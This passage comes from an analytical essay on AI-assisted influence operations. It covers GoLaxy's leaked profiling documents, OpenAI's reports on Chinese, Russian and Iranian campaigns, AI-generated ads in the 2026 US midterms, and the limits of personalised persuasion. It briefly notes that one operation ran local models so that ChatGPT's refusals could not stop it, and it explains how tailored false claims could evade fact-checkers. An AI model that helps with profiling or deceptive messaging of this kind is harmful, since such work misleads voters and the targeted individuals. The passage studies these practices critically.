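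The best-known evidence of profiling comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed a set of its internal documents, which total 399 pages according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", also called GoPro, which GoLaxy claims can target individual social media users, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. According to The Record, the company collects millions of pieces of data from social platforms, builds psychological profiles and uses generative AI to write the content.

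GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. According to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy also had profiles of over 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, along with maps of government institutions that recorded their attitudes to China. Its active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific region.

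GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents in August 2025 because the researchers had not yet released them. Vanderbilt has since published them as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so outsiders can now examine them. According to Defense One (2025), the documents indicate that the firm worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, although there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly.

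Even if every page of the GoLaxy documents is genuine, a company's description of its own product is weak evidence that the product works. Cambridge Analytica's managers also made large claims about psychological profiles. The documents suggest that GoLaxy collected data on named people and wanted to write for individuals, but they do not establish that a tailored message changed anyone's opinion. A file on a member of Congress could also be used for surveillance, or for deciding whom to approach, without any persuasive message.

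There are signs of profiling beyond GoLaxy. OpenAI has described a Chinese operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on dozens of platforms. A user who seemed to be linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried to draft status reports about it with ChatGPT. The operation ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers to write content and profile targets, among other tasks, so refusals by ChatGPT could not have prevented that work. The number of staff also suggests that AI had not made the rest of the operation cheap.

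Most of the activity in OpenAI's other recent reports was much less personalised. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that made comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Almost every household pays for electricity, so the accounts could use this story without profiling individual readers. In August, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Russian users had promoted a think tank. Some of its supposed researchers said it had listed them falsely.

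OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that show how propagandists deal with distribution. In one, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, partly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what it published seemed to be their own research rather than AI-generated text, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

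The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in publications under the names of invented journalists. An article in an established publication reaches its existing readers and gains some of its credibility. Both operations used false identities to get other people to carry their message, which fits Simon and Altay's argument that attention and trust are scarcer than text. But they also show that this scarcity can be overcome. If AI helps somebody deceive one editor, it can help with distribution too, and the person worth profiling may be the editor rather than the thousands of readers.

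OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-level scale, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. The scale measures how far an operation's material spreads and whether prominent people or institutions pick it up, not how many people change their minds. The operators reported successes to their superiors, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

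US campaigns used AI openly and on a much larger scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The increase is so large partly because they spent only about $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

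By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, with $137 million spent on them, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. That is an average of about $620,000 per ad, which would pay for more than 12 million views of each at the $50 per 1,000 views that Chen and colleagues used for YouTube. Many of the ads may have run at other prices and on television, but the average is clearly what one would expect from mass advertising. A campaign that wrote a separate ad for every voter would have millions of versions and spend a few cents or dollars on each.

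The content was also broad. Republican campaigns used AI to show their opponents next to figures such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Such images rely on a group cue that works on millions of Republican voters for the same reason, so campaigns can make them without knowing any particular voter's personality.

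AI made these ads cheaper to produce, yet campaigns still paid $187 million to get people to see them. That supports the distribution argument, at least for campaigns that buy their audience. The spending does not show that the ads worked, because campaigns have often paid for ads with little or no measurable effect. To find out whether AI made a difference, researchers would have to show similar voters an AI-made ad, a conventional ad with the same message, or neither.

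An AI-generated ad is not necessarily disinformation either. Some uses of AI are harmless, such as replacing stock footage, and viewers may recognise others as satire. Viewers have more trouble judging an ad when the campaign does not disclose how it was made. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

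### A falsehood that needs no profile

Small gains from personalisation are weak evidence of how dangerous AI disinformation is overall. If $G$ is zero in the formula at the start of this section, 1,000 people still believe the lie about pensions. In the UK conversation experiments, nearly all of the persuasive effect remained without a profile.

A profile may also be less useful to a liar than to an honest campaigner, because matching messages to people gains nothing when one message works best on everybody. An honest campaigner has to choose among true arguments, some of which matter only to renters or only to farmers, while a liar can invent a claim that would alarm almost anyone, such as a secret plan to tax pensions, and send it to the whole region. This is a deduction from how matching works, and the experiments on personalised persuasion have not tested it with invented claims.

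Simon and Altay argue, more hopefully, that models may persuade best when the evidence is on their side. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, the model weakened belief in false conspiracies but not in real ones, such as the CIA's secret MK-Ultra programme. They leave open how far this pattern holds, since a model can also select true facts to support a dubious conclusion. Later experiments are less reassuring, because the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

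Personalisation could still help a propagandist by hiding false claims from people who would rebut them. When a campaign makes a false claim on television, journalists and opponents can see it and reply. If a model tells pensioners that a new tax will take their savings and tells young renters that it will raise their rent, each group sees only its own version, and a fact-checker may see neither. The two claims could even contradict each other. In a typical experiment, nobody rebuts either the generic or the personalised message, so the measured gain from personalisation leaves out any advantage from avoiding rebuttal. Researchers could test for this advantage by showing some participants a correction after the message, and making people who got a personalised version less likely to see one.
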